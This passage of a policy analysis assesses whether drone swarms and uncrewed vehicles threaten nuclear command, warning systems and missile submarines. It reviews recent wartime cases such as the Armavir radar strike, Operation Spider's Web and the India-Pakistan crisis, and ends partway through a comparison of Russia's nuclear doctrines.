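An attacker who destroyed a state's command posts would still have to fear its missile submarines. Analysts have disputed for a decade whether uncrewed vehicles could find them. BASIC, a British research group that works on nuclear disarmament, published papers arguing that swarms of uncrewed vessels would endanger Britain's missile submarines. It then published a skeptical reply, *Concerning SSBN Vulnerability*. Jonathan Gates (2016) was also skeptical, arguing in *Is the SSBN Deterrent Vulnerable to Autonomous Drones?* that few of the sensors drones carry could detect a deeply submerged submarine. Baker (2024), however, argues in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* that uncrewed vessels are making the ocean much more transparent and that American policymakers must prepare for a day when sensors are everywhere.

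*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), the most recent detailed assessment, supports the skeptics. It examines quantum sensors, artificial intelligence, satellites and advanced acoustics, and finds that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes, offers a real but incremental improvement. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to the submarine forces that can survive today.

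Fetter and Sankaran illustrate the scale of the problem by assuming, optimistically, that a quantum sensor could reliably detect a submarine from five kilometers, despite natural magnetic noise far stronger than the signal. Existing magnetic sensors work at a few hundred meters. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to detect it from ten times as far away.

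A drone with this sensor would search a strip ten kilometers wide. At 120 kilometers an hour, it would cover about 29,000 square kilometers a day. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometers of ocean and still reach targets in Russia, so searching all of it once a day would take about 10,000 aircraft in constant flight. The same search would take 100,000 underwater vehicles moving at a tenth of the speed. Fetter and Sankaran compare the first figure to the number of commercial airplanes in flight at any moment, and the second to the number of ships at sea.

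A daily search would not be enough to track a submarine. A day after a drone detected it, one moving at five knots could be anywhere within an area of about 155,000 square kilometers, which is larger than Greece.

Drones could more easily search for submarines that patrol smaller seas. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, explains that Russian and Chinese missile submarines are easier to detect than American ones and stay relatively close to home, in areas called bastions that ships, aircraft and attack submarines protect. With the same hypothetical sensor, about 350 underwater vehicles, a number a rich country could afford, could search a sea of one million square kilometers every day.

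But the sensor does not exist in a practical form. Stefanick expects new sensors and uncrewed vehicles to do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them, because a state can install and maintain such equipment much more easily near its own coast than in an enemy's waters. He thinks submarines will remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. He also stresses that algorithms can extract only limited information from noisy and deliberately deceptive data. AI is improving fast enough that forecasts about signal processing could prove wrong, but no algorithm can recover a sound too faint for the sensor to register.

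An attacker could avoid a search by waiting near a port and following a submarine as it leaves, but the pursuing drone would need great endurance. WCAPS's *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?* cites Admiral Jonathan Greenert, a former head of the US Navy, as saying that underwater drones' batteries lasted only a few hours. Batteries have improved, but Fetter and Sankaran argue that only a nuclear-powered vehicle could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. Russia has developed one, the Poseidon, but as a nuclear weapon rather than a quiet pursuer. The submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys.

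The pursuer would then have to report the submarine's position over acoustic links that *Monitoring of Underwater Critical Infrastructures* (2023) describes as unreliable and limited in range. A vehicle could surface to use radio, but it might lose the submarine while doing so.

Horowitz (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China's underwater vehicles and its "Transparent Oceans" program of undersea sensing show "the ambition, though not yet the capacity" to challenge American power under the sea. He called his conclusions tentative because little public information exists.

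Cutting a submarine off from its leaders might be easier than finding it. Besides satellites and aircraft, states use large low-frequency transmitters on shore, whose signals can reach a submerged submarine. An attacker could damage a transmitter, which is as exposed as any other large antenna, without knowing where the submarine is. But the attacker would have to block every other channel too, and keep them all blocked, because a submarine can wait for weeks. It might also have standing instructions, as British submarines do.

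The more realistic danger at sea is probably an incidental attack. Stefanick notes that ordinary naval operations in or near the bastions could threaten missile submarines. If an American swarm searched those waters for attack submarines during a conventional war, Russian or Chinese leaders could not rule out that it was also looking for their nuclear weapons.

### Space: a few large satellites or thousands of small ones

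Traditionally, a few large, expensive satellites have watched for missile launches and carried nuclear orders, often from geosynchronous orbit, so an attacker could disable much of the system by disabling a few of them. Edelman notes that Russia and China have both tested missiles that can destroy a satellite, and Fetter and Sankaran report indications that both plan to use anti-satellite weapons early in a conflict.

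Small maneuvering satellites could threaten the same targets from nearby. They might jam a satellite's signals, block or damage its sensors, or push it out of position. The attacker would not need a true swarm, because the targets follow predictable orbits. The main advantage over a missile would be surprise. A missile takes time to climb to high orbit, and early-warning satellites can detect its launch. A small satellite that has spent weeks near its target could act within minutes, and several could act at once.

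The target's owner would have trouble interpreting such an approach. A satellite that can inspect, repair or refuel another can also damage it, and China has docked with one of its own dead satellites and towed it away. States inspect one another's satellites in peacetime without starting a war, so a close approach is weak evidence of an attack. In a crisis, leaders may be less willing to tolerate one. Even after a satellite stops working, they might not know at once whether an enemy, debris or a technical fault was responsible. This uncertainty would matter most for satellites that serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

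Fetter and Sankaran mention proposals for keep-out zones around certain high-altitude satellites. A zone would make an approach less ambiguous, since other states would know where they were not supposed to go, though it would not physically stop anything. It could also give the owner of the protected satellite time to respond. If another satellite entered a 100-kilometer zone and closed in at ten meters per second, the owner would have almost three hours to ask questions, move its satellite or alert its leaders. A faster approach would leave less time but would also look more hostile.

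Large constellations offer stronger protection. SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink communications satellites by April 2024, at about $250,000 each. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 of them, two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth. If an enemy destroyed 60, a single Falcon 9 rocket launch could replace them. They suggest that this constellation could become an extremely resilient backup for the satellites that now carry nuclear orders, and that small infrared sensors on similar satellites could detect missile launches.

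Having large numbers of satellites favors the defender. Sending one small satellite after each large one costs an attacker far less than the defender stands to lose, but that advantage disappears if the attacker has to chase thousands of cheap satellites. A constellation can still have shared weaknesses, such as common software or a few ground stations. Edelman also reports concern that Russia might set off a nuclear weapon in space, which could disable many satellites at once, though this would be a nuclear attack and would not require a swarm.

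### How many command paths fail

The same reasoning about numbers applies to a state's communications. Suppose there are *k* independent paths by which leaders can send an order, and an attack cuts each with probability *d*. All of them fail with probability

*d*ᵏ

If the attack has an 80 percent chance of cutting each path, it has about a 33 percent chance of cutting all five and about an 11 percent chance of cutting all ten. To have a 90 percent chance of cutting all ten, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance of cutting each one.

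We can combine this with the earlier calculation. Suppose the attacker sends 100 drones against each of ten paths, 1,000 in total, and has a 63 percent chance of disabling each path. It has only about a 1 percent chance of cutting all ten, but almost a 90 percent chance of cutting at least half. Such an attack would almost certainly fail to prevent retaliation, yet it would leave the victim's leaders with a badly damaged command system and strong reasons to fear what was coming next.

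The paths may also be less independent than they seem. Two radio systems might use the same power supply, and a satellite link and a telephone line might pass through the same building. Hays warns that many critical parts of the American system are close together, so one coordinated attack could degrade several at once. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a shared weakness disables every path, and that otherwise each path still fails independently with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that all of them fail is then about 46 percent with five paths and 29 percent with ten. Adding more paths cannot reduce it below 20 percent.

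For this reason, a state gains more from adding a different kind of communications path than from duplicating one it already has. A second antenna at the same site protects against the failure of the first, but an aircraft that can relay orders also protects against the loss of the site.

Warning is easier to disrupt than communication. A single working path is enough to send an order, but current US policy allows land-based missiles to be launched on warning only if satellites and radars both detect the attack. Suppose an attacker has independent 30 percent chances of disabling the satellites and the radars. The attacker would have only a 9 percent chance of disabling both, but a 51 percent chance of disabling at least one, which is enough to rule out launch on warning.

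Fetter and Sankaran suggest that the United States might relax this requirement if Russia deployed hundreds of hypersonic gliders, which radars detect late. A government that had just lost its radars to drones might be tempted to do the same. It would then rely on one kind of evidence when mistakes were most likely. If it kept the requirement, it would have to ride out an attack before retaliating.

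### What swarms add to missiles and cyberattack

The table rates how exposed the main parts of a command system seem to be to uncrewed platforms with conventional weapons. The ratings are rough judgments, and a particular country's system could differ greatly from them.

| Part of the system | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-based warning radars | High | They are large, fixed and in the open |
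| Antennas and shore transmitters | High one by one, lower as a group | Other paths can carry the same order |
| Command aircraft | High when parked, low in flight | Small drones cannot easily catch an aircraft in flight |
| Small numbers of large satellites | Fairly high | Their orbits are predictable and there are few spares |
| Large satellite constellations | Low, apart from shared weaknesses | Each loss matters little and replacements are cheap |
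| Mobile command posts | Low unless the attacker can track them | Disguise and decoys |
| Deeply buried command posts | Low, though their outside links are exposed | Small warheads cannot reach them |
| Submarines on patrol | Very low in the open ocean | Short detection ranges and poor underwater communication |

For a state that already has long-range nuclear missiles, swarms would add little to its ability to carry out a full decapitation strike. Missiles are faster than drones, and their warheads can destroy hardened buildings and everything around them. Wright and Fetter conclude that even orbital weapons are not a game-changing advance and that ordinary ones would not make an attacker confident of preventing retaliation. Drones with conventional warheads would provide even less confidence. In such an attack, drones would mainly play the supporting role Johnson describes, clearing the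 way for the missiles.

Cyberattack is a closer competitor to swarms. It need not physically cross a border, may leave fewer clues about who was responsible, and could affect many parts of a system at once. Hays observes that the age of much American equipment partly protects it, but that connecting it to newer digital components creates openings. However, a cyberattacker often cannot know beforehand whether an attack will work, and defenders may restore a system within hours. Physical damage to a radar is easier to confirm and may take months to repair. The two methods could also support each other. Fetter and Sankaran suggest that cyberattacks on radars and air defenses could help uncrewed aircraft get deep into enemy territory.

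Swarms mainly add a way to damage a nuclear command system without nuclear weapons or long-range missiles. Many more states could attack this way, and a leader might consider it a limited step in a conventional war. The most exposed functions are warning and some communications, and losing part of either is more likely to alarm a government than to disarm it.

The danger is greater for smaller nuclear states. Neighbors such as India and Pakistan are close enough for relatively cheap drones to reach important sites, and a poorer state may have few radars, no early-warning satellites and few ways to send an order. If a state has only three independent ways to send an order and an attack has an 80 percent chance of cutting each one, the state loses all three about half the time.

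## Wartime cases: drone attacks on nuclear forces, warning radars and leaders

Since 2022, drones have destroyed nuclear-capable bombers on the ground and damaged early-warning radars. There is no public evidence that a true swarm took part in any of these attacks, and no government responded with nuclear weapons. The strikes that came closest to decapitation, India's attack near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters and the killing of Iran's leaders, relied mainly on missiles and aircraft.

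### Russia's early-warning radars

On 22 May 2024, Ukrainian drones attacked an early-warning station at Armavir in southern Russia, where two large radars watch for ballistic missiles. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that satellite images confirmed damage to at least one of them. TWZ's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* (2024) describes ground photographs showing severe damage to both radar buildings. A few days later, drones attacked another station, at Orsk, about 1,500 kilometers from Ukrainian-held territory. Images showed signs of fire around the site but no visible damage to the radar.

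A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the stations monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton 2024) finds this partly plausible for Armavir. The radar there could probably detect some of the American ballistic missiles that Ukraine was firing at Crimea, so the strike may have been an incidental attack of the kind Acton had warned about. But the radar covered only a small part of the war zone, and the missiles were getting through anyway. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russian forces in Ukraine, so that attack is much harder to explain as part of the conventional war.

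The Russian government said little. Dmitry Rogozin, a senator and former deputy prime minister, was the first official to acknowledge the attacks. He speculated on social media that the United States had known about them or even directed them. On 3 June the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response" and blamed Washington for failing to stop Ukraine. Russia held exercises with tactical nuclear weapons in the same week as the Armavir strike, but the defense ministry had announced them earlier in the month and they began the day before the strike, so they were not a reaction to it.

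American officials were worried enough to complain to Ukraine. Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do* suggested that the world might briefly have come closer to a catastrophic nuclear accident. Acton thinks the strikes probably did little harm to Russia's warning system as a whole, because it has some redundancy. But he thinks they still raised the risk of nuclear use, because Russia could not know that Ukraine would stop at two stations and might suspect that Washington had chosen the targets. He expected a worried Russia to be more likely to make nuclear threats or raise its alert level than to use a nuclear weapon.

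Acton also asks American readers to imagine their own reaction. The first Trump administration explicitly threatened that it might use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacked American early-warning radars, and the Biden administration did not rule this out.

It is uncertain how much redundancy Russia has in its early-warning system. In December 2025, Podvig wrote in *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one of Russia's early-warning satellites appeared to be working, though a few weeks later he thought the satellites might not be "dead yet". If they are in poor condition, Russia depends more on its radars, and another strike like the one on Armavir would matter more than the first did.

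None of the published accounts describes drones that coordinated with one another. They had little need to, against large fixed targets.

### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into the country. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defense intelligence company Janes, describes how the operation worked. Over 18 months of planning, Ukrainian agents brought drones and explosives into Russia and assembled wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Trucks carried 117 drones close to five air bases. The group meant for Ukrainka, in the Far East, never attacked because its munitions exploded on the way. The others took off at about the same time and reached bases as far away as the Arctic and eastern Siberia.

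The Ukrainian government said the attack had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. President Zelensky claimed it had damaged 34 percent of Russia's strategic bombers that carry cruise missiles. Janes compared video of the attack with satellite images taken before and after, and could confirm much less damage.

| Aircraft | Destroyed | Damaged | Possibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-95MS long-range bomber | 7 | 1 | 1 |
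| Tu-22M3 medium-range bomber | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A-50 radar aircraft | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| An-12 transport | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 8 |

*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the same numbers of destroyed bombers, though it relies partly on Janes. The Ukrainian claim of at least 13 destroyed aircraft is therefore close to the independent count, but the claim of 41 hits is almost twice the 22 aircraft that Janes lists as even possibly damaged. Some of the difference could be hits that caused no damage visible in satellite images.

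The figure of 34 percent needs more correction. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* counts 126 bombers in the Russian fleet. Since 41 is about 33 percent of that, the claim seems to treat every hit as a damaged bomber. By Janes' count, Ukraine destroyed about 9 percent of these bombers, and the share rises to 15 percent if every damaged or possibly damaged one is included.

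The effect on Russia's ability to retaliate was smaller still. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. Only about 200 of these are at bomber bases, and they are not normally loaded on the bombers. If Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, Russia would still have had about 1,600 warheads on land-based and submarine missiles, many of them ready to launch within minutes. Ukraine attacked the bombers because they fire conventional cruise missiles at its cities. One video shows a drone flying beneath one of these missiles on a bomber's wing.

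The drones do not seem to have formed a swarm, despite the title of the CSIS article. CSIS emphasizes automation, saying that drones independently found their targets with software trained to recognize Russian aircraft. Janes gives human pilots a larger role. The drones used common open-source software that can fly a planned route and send data over mobile phone networks. Pilots, who may have been in Ukraine, probably took control near the targets. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and finished the attack using AI. That is a form of autonomy, but neither account describes drones sharing information or changing their plans together. People had arranged the timing of the massed attack beforehand.

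Ukraine needed a year and a half of secret work inside Russia, and accurate knowledge of where the aircraft would be, to launch cheap drones next to their targets. Parked bombers are visible from space. The failure at Ukrainka would have mattered more in a decapitation strike, which has to succeed in several places at once.

Russia's defense ministry claimed to have repelled most of the attacks but admitted that aircraft had caught fire at two bases. Russian officials alleged Western involvement, and Putin told President Trump that he would respond. Within days of the attack, CSIS wrote that it saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture, even though the attack arguably met one of Russian doctrine's conditions for nuclear use.

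CSIS also found that Russia had reacted more strongly in earlier cases when it saw Western help. When Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable bombers with its own drones in 2023, the Russian government issued routine statements. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia, Russia launched a nuclear-capable intermediate-range missile at Ukraine. This suggests that Russian leaders care at least as much about who is behind an attack as about what it hits.

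### Protecting the bombers

Russia's clearest practical response has been to move its aircraft. Kristensen and colleagues report that satellite images since June 2025 show most Tu-95s at Ukrainka, the base that Ukraine failed to hit. Russia stopped sending its other long-range bomber, the Tu-160, to Belaya, one of the bases Ukraine hit, and spread those aircraft across several other bases. It had already moved most bombers away from Engels, near the Volga, because of drone attacks that began in 2022. Work on a nuclear weapons storage bunker at Engels has stalled, and Kristensen and colleagues think Russia may intend to keep fewer weapons there. They also mention a report of anti-drone nets at a nuclear submarine base in the Pacific.

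Ukraine has kept attacking Russian bombers. In August 2026, Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had hit a Tu-95MS at Engels, according to the Slovak news report *Ukrajinské drony udreli hlboko v Rusku* (ta3, 2026). *Nov hud udarec za Rusijo*, a Slovenian report, describes a Tu-95MS with a heavily damaged right wing, which analysts thought was beyond repair. The report says this was the second hit at the same base in six weeks. The two reports may cover some of the same attacks.

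In November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff said it had hit five aircraft at Savasleyka, about 420 miles from the border. Cole's *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* identifies three of them as MiG-31s, which Russia uses to launch the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Ukraine did not name the weapon it used, and Russian bloggers guessed that it was either cruise missiles or jet-powered drones. Earlier satellite images had shown imitation MiG-31s painted on the tarmac and tires piled on the real ones, but these measures evidently did not protect all of the jets.

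In the same month, a Ukrainian air force spokesman said Russia was relocating its bombers again, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Strikes Put Russia's Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*. The Ukrainian government backs the outlet, but the spokesman did not exaggerate the strikes' effect, saying the bombers could return to European Russia within half a day and that Russia had no intention of retiring them.

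Dispersal, decoys and nets protect weapons rather than command, so they are counter-decapitation measures only in a loose sense. The theory of crisis instability tends to neglect such responses. They allow a government that has lost aircraft to drones to make the next attack harder without launching earlier or giving anyone new authority. Not all wartime nuclear activity reflects fear of drones. *Russia begins nuclear drills amid intensifying drone war* (Sobhan, 2026) describes three days of nationwide nuclear exercises in May 2026 that coincided with heavy drone attacks, but the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected.

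### The claimed attack on Putin's residence

On 29 December 2025, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, accused Ukraine of sending 91 long-range drones against Putin's residence at Valdai, in the Novgorod region northwest of Moscow, the previous night. He said Russian defenses had shot down all of them and nobody was hurt, according to Meduza's *'Russia is at it again'* (2025). Zelensky, who had met Trump in Florida the day before, called the story a lie meant to disrupt peace talks.

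The Kremlin at first refused to provide evidence. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said none was needed for such a large attack (Hubenko, Tamsut and Sobhan, 2025, *Ukraine updates*). But on 31 December the defense ministry published a map, a video of a downed drone in a snowy forest and the testimony of a villager who said he had heard explosions.

The new material did not settle much. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Reveals More Details* (2025) identifies several problems:

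- The ministry now said it had shot down 41 drones over the Novgorod region, but its earlier reports had given 18.
- It had shot down the other 50 around 520 kilometers from the residence, over regions that Ukrainian drones regularly cross, and did not explain how it knew where they were going.
- More than a dozen Valdai residents told independent reporters that they had heard nothing that night.

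The Kyiv Independent's *Russia shares dubious 'evidence' of Ukrainian drone attack* reports that nobody could verify where or when the military filmed the drone, and that the ministry did not explain how it identified the drone's target.

The CIA concluded that Ukraine had not attacked the residence and had been trying to hit a military site elsewhere, an unnamed official told the *Wall Street Journal*, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Finds Ukraine Did Not Attack Putin's Valdai Residence* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *CIA rejects Putin's claim of Ukrainian attack on his residence* reports that Russian military intelligence gave American officials what it described as proof. Trump had been "very angry" when Putin first told him about the alleged attack. On 4 January, however, he said that US officials had determined that Ukraine did not target the residence, according to Superville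 and Madhani's *'Something happened nearby'* (2026). The CIA's finding also suggests that part of the Russian account could have been an honest mistake, since there may have been real drones over the region with a different target.

Lavrov said that Russia had already chosen targets for retaliation and would revise its position in the peace talks. In early January, Russia fired a powerful hypersonic missile at Ukraine along with drones and other weapons, according to Michigan Public's *Ukrainian drones set fire to Russian oil depot* (2026). This attack, which may have been the promised retaliation, was not nuclear.

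The episode is poor evidence of how Russia would respond to a real attempt on its president. If officials invented the attack, their response reflects what they wanted from the negotiations. If they were honestly mistaken, they were still responding to drones that had already failed. The episode is better evidence of how long attribution can take. The American government had excellent intelligence and a strong interest in the truth, yet its president went several days without a clear public answer. In a fast-moving crisis, an invented or mistaken claim of a decapitation attempt could do damage before anyone refuted it.

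Even if the Russian account were true, drones 520 kilometers away would have needed almost three more hours to reach Valdai at 180 kilometers an hour. Killing Putin would not have ended Russia's ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues write that the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff are also believed to carry briefcases for authorizing nuclear use, and the Perimeter system exists in case all three die.

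Drones had reached one of Putin's official buildings before, in May 2023, when two struck the roof of the Kremlin. Russia called it an assassination attempt. The attack fell far short of a decapitation strike, but the drones got through the defenses of one of the best-protected buildings in the country.

### India's strike near Pakistan's nuclear headquarters

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days after terrorists killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) calls the conflict the first drone warfare between the two countries. Pakistan sent several waves of drones, which Indian defenses seem to have largely defeated. But a missile strike caused the most concern about nuclear command.

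On 10 May, India hit Nur Khan, an air base in Rawalpindi just over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. According to BusinessWorld, an official said the strike damaged two roofs and the hangar of a refueling plane. An Indian officer said it hit an operations command center. There is no report of damage to the division's headquarters.

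The location mattered because Pakistani leaders reportedly already feared the decapitation of their nuclear command. A US official familiar with Pakistan's nuclear program told the *New York Times* that this was the country's deepest fear, according to The Week (2025). This is some of the most direct testimony that a nuclear-armed government worries about conventional decapitation, although the official was unnamed and not Pakistani.

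Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Outlook India's *Pakistan PM's Advisor Warns Of Near-Nuclear Crisis After BrahMos Missile Strike* quotes him as saying that a mistake could have led to nuclear war. Sanaullah had a political interest in making India look reckless. He also did not explain why Pakistan would have had to decide before the missile landed, when it could have waited half a minute and found out.

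A cheap drone would have left as little time as the missile only if nobody noticed it until it was about two kilometers away. Small drones are also too light to plausibly carry a nuclear warhead, but the country under attack still wouldn't know whether nuclear missiles might follow.

Pakistan retaliated with conventional weapons, and its foreign minister said the attack on Nur Khan had left the country no other option. Star Tribune's *Nuclear war avoided, again. But next time?* mentions reports that the prime minister convened the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister denied at the time that it had met. Even an announcement of a meeting could have been a signal to Washington, which helped arrange a ceasefire that evening.

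Experts disagree about how dangerous the crisis was. A Stimson Center study by the political scientist Christopher Clary found less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises between the two countries. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former military officers, concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control escalation. Clary told reporters, however, that Pakistan may have perceived the strike as more dangerous than India intended. These views are compatible if the strike's location alarmed Pakistani leaders but they remained confident that their weapons and command system would survive. McClafferty conducted her interviews after the crisis had ended peacefully, though, which may have made it seem more controllable.

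According to The Week (2026), India also denied reports that it had hit Kirana Hills, a rumored nuclear storage site. The same article describes a constitutional amendment Pakistan passed in November 2025 that put the Strategic Plans Division under a new chief of defense forces. This concentrated control in one senior officer, whereas the theory predicts that a government worried mainly about decapitation would want more people to be able to give a launch order. Pakistan may have secretly arranged for others to give that order, and the amendment may have had more to do with domestic politics.

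### The killing of Iranian leaders

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it is the main recent example of conventional attacks killing a state's top leaders. On 13 June 2025, Israel opened a 12-day war by killing senior Iranian commanders, including the chief of the general staff, Mohammad Bagheri, and the head of the Revolutionary Guards, Hossein Salami. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger air campaign and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day.

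Drones had a supporting role in 2025. TWZ's *Iranian Attacks On Prized Missile Defense Radars Are A Wake-Up Call* describes how Israel used drones and missiles at close range to destroy important Iranian air defenses so that long-range weapons could reach their targets. Johnson expects swarms to play a very similar role, although no public evidence shows that these drones coordinated as a swarm. Israel used intelligence to find the leaders, and aircraft and missiles to kill them.

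The killings did not prevent retaliation. In 2025, Iran began firing ballistic missiles at Israel within a day. In 2026, it attacked American bases and Gulf states on the day Khamenei died. By early May it had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures or pieces of equipment at US military sites, according to a *Washington Post* analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Either enough commanders survived to give orders or the forces already had instructions to follow. TWZ notes that Iran's attacks declined sharply after the first days, so the campaign reduced Iran's ability to fight. Such a decline matters a great deal in a conventional war, but it would help an attacker little if the first salvo had been nuclear.

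The case gives nuclear-armed states a concrete reason to worry, because it suggests that a powerful attacker can find and kill leaders with conventional weapons. But it also suggests that killing leaders is not enough to stop the forces they command. Iran's attackers had advantages that few others would have, including some of the world's best air forces and intelligence services. They may also have been willing to try only because Iran could not respond with nuclear weapons.

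### Iran's attacks on warning radars

On the first day of the 2026 war, Iran retaliated by hitting a large early-warning radar in Qatar that can detect ballistic missiles up to 5,000 kilometers away. Satellite images showed damage to at least one of the radar's three faces. The Aviationist (2026) describes later photographs of burnt components and wiring, but could not determine whether the radar still worked. Iran said it had used a missile, but Ynet reports assessments that the weapon was probably a drone.

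Iran also damaged, and probably destroyed, a smaller American missile-defense radar in Jordan. TWZ reports signs of damage at several similar sites and to satellite communications equipment at a US naval headquarters in Bahrain, where a video shows a drone striking a dome. The manufacturer has built only 16 of the smaller radars, at $250 million to $300 million each, and replacing one takes years. According to TWZ, a small drone carrying a grenade-sized explosive could disable some radars for a long time.

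An expert told ABC News that losing one of the smaller radars leaves the regional network only "partially blinded", because other radars can share their data. The known American response was to rush a replacement to Jordan. This case barely tested the earlier threat to answer attacks on warning radars with nuclear weapons, because the damaged radar in Qatar belongs to Qatar, and the United States has other radars and satellites to detect an attack on its own territory.

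### Whether restraint means the fear is overstated

Leaders may be harder to frighten than the theory assumes. Russia is the best evidence for this. It lost bombers and at least one warning radar during a major war, and suspected the United States of involvement, but it responded with complaints, conventional attacks and better protection for its aircraft. Pakistan was also restrained after a strike that almost reached its nuclear headquarters. If every attack on nuclear-related equipment pushed leaders strongly towards nuclear use, clearer signs of this should have appeared by now.

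None of these attacks put retaliation in doubt. Nearly 90 percent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads were out of reach of Spider's Web, and most of its warning radars kept working after the strike on Armavir. India did not hit Pakistan's nuclear headquarters. Leaders confident that they could still retaliate had no reason to launch early, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they would do without that confidence.

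The attacks on Russia were also less ambiguous because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and so could not have been preparing a nuclear strike. To fear one, Russian leaders would have had to believe that the United States was about to attack, at a time when American officials were publicly trying to limit the war. If American drones had damaged the same radars during a war between Russia and NATO, the ambiguity that worries Acton would have been much greater.

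Some of the effects may also be secret. Satellites can show that Russia has moved its bombers, but not whether it has changed its rules for launching missiles or delegating authority. Eisenhower's predelegation instructions stayed secret for about four decades. Russia revised its published doctrine in November 2024, partly to cover massed drone attacks, but Kristensen and colleagues say it is unclear whether its military plans changed.

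The cases are therefore good evidence that a nuclear-armed state can absorb limited drone attacks on its nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, but weak evidence about how one would respond to an attack that hits leaders, sensors and communications together, because nobody has tried that against such a state. Past restraint could even raise the risk of a more dangerous attack. McClafferty argues that India and Pakistan took greater conventional risks because both believed the fighting would stay below the nuclear threshold, and Ukraine has continued to strike nuclear-capable aircraft after seeing that Russia did not escalate.

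| Case | Weapons | Damage | Swarm? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian radars, May 2024 | Drones | At least one radar damaged | No evidence | Russia warned of an "asymmetrical response" |
| Nur Khan, May 2025 | Missiles | Air base buildings | No | Pakistan retaliated conventionally |
| Spider's Web, June 2025 | 117 small drones | 12 aircraft destroyed, by Janes' count | No, massed drones | Russia blamed the West and moved its bombers |
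| Iranian leaders, 2025 and 2026 | Mainly aircraft and missiles, with drones against air defenses in 2025 | Senior commanders and the supreme leader killed | No evidence | Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, retaliated conventionally |
| Valdai, December 2025 | 91 drones, according to Russia | None | No evidence of an attack | Russia promised retaliation and a tougher negotiating position |
| Radars in Qatar and Jordan, 2026 | Drones and missiles | At least two radars damaged | No evidence | The United States sent a replacement to Jordan |
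| Russian air bases, August to November 2026 | Drones, and possibly missiles | Several aircraft hit, according to Ukraine | No evidence | Russia moved its bombers again, according to Ukraine |

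## Doctrine and official statements: which governments say they fear this

Governments have said very little in public that connects drone swarms with decapitation strikes. Russia appears to be the only nuclear-armed state whose published conditions for nuclear use mention drones, and it lists them alongside bombers and cruise missiles. North Korea threatens nuclear retaliation for any attack that endangers its nuclear command, whatever the weapon. Chinese and American writing about threats to nuclear command focuses on missiles, space weapons and cyberattack.

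### Telling fear from signalling

A government's public warning about decapitation is weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Leaders who fear an attack have a reason to say so, because the threat of nuclear retaliation may deter it, but leaders without this fear may say the same thing to frighten rivals into concessions.

A nuclear warning is weak evidence that the government issuing it is afraid, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to be afraid or unafraid. If a frightened government would issue a warning 90 percent of the time and an unafraid one 80 percent of the time, a warning raises the probability of fear from 50 to about 53 percent. If a frightened government would take some expensive protective measure 40 percent of the time and an unafraid one only 5 percent of the time, seeing that measure instead raises the probability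 from 50 to about 89 percent.

Defensive measures are better evidence that leaders fear drones when they suit that particular threat. A deep command bunker like the one at Kosvinsky Kamen is weak evidence. Short-range air defenses on an office roof are better evidence, because they are of little use against a ballistic missile. Officials have less reason to exaggerate in private or in articles for their colleagues, though officers may still play up a threat that justifies their own branch's budget.

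A government that takes no visible measures may still fear a decapitation strike, since it may loosen its control over nuclear weapons in secret, as Eisenhower did.

### Russia's doctrines of 2020 and 2024

Russia kept its detailed policy on nuclear use secret until June 2020, when it published a short document on nuclear deterrence. Putin approved a new version on 19 November 2024. The table compares the conditions for nuclear use in the two versions, using CNA's translation of the first, *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), and the Russian Foreign Ministry's official English version of the second, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024).

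| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile launch | Reliable information about missiles attacking Russia or its allies | Unchanged |
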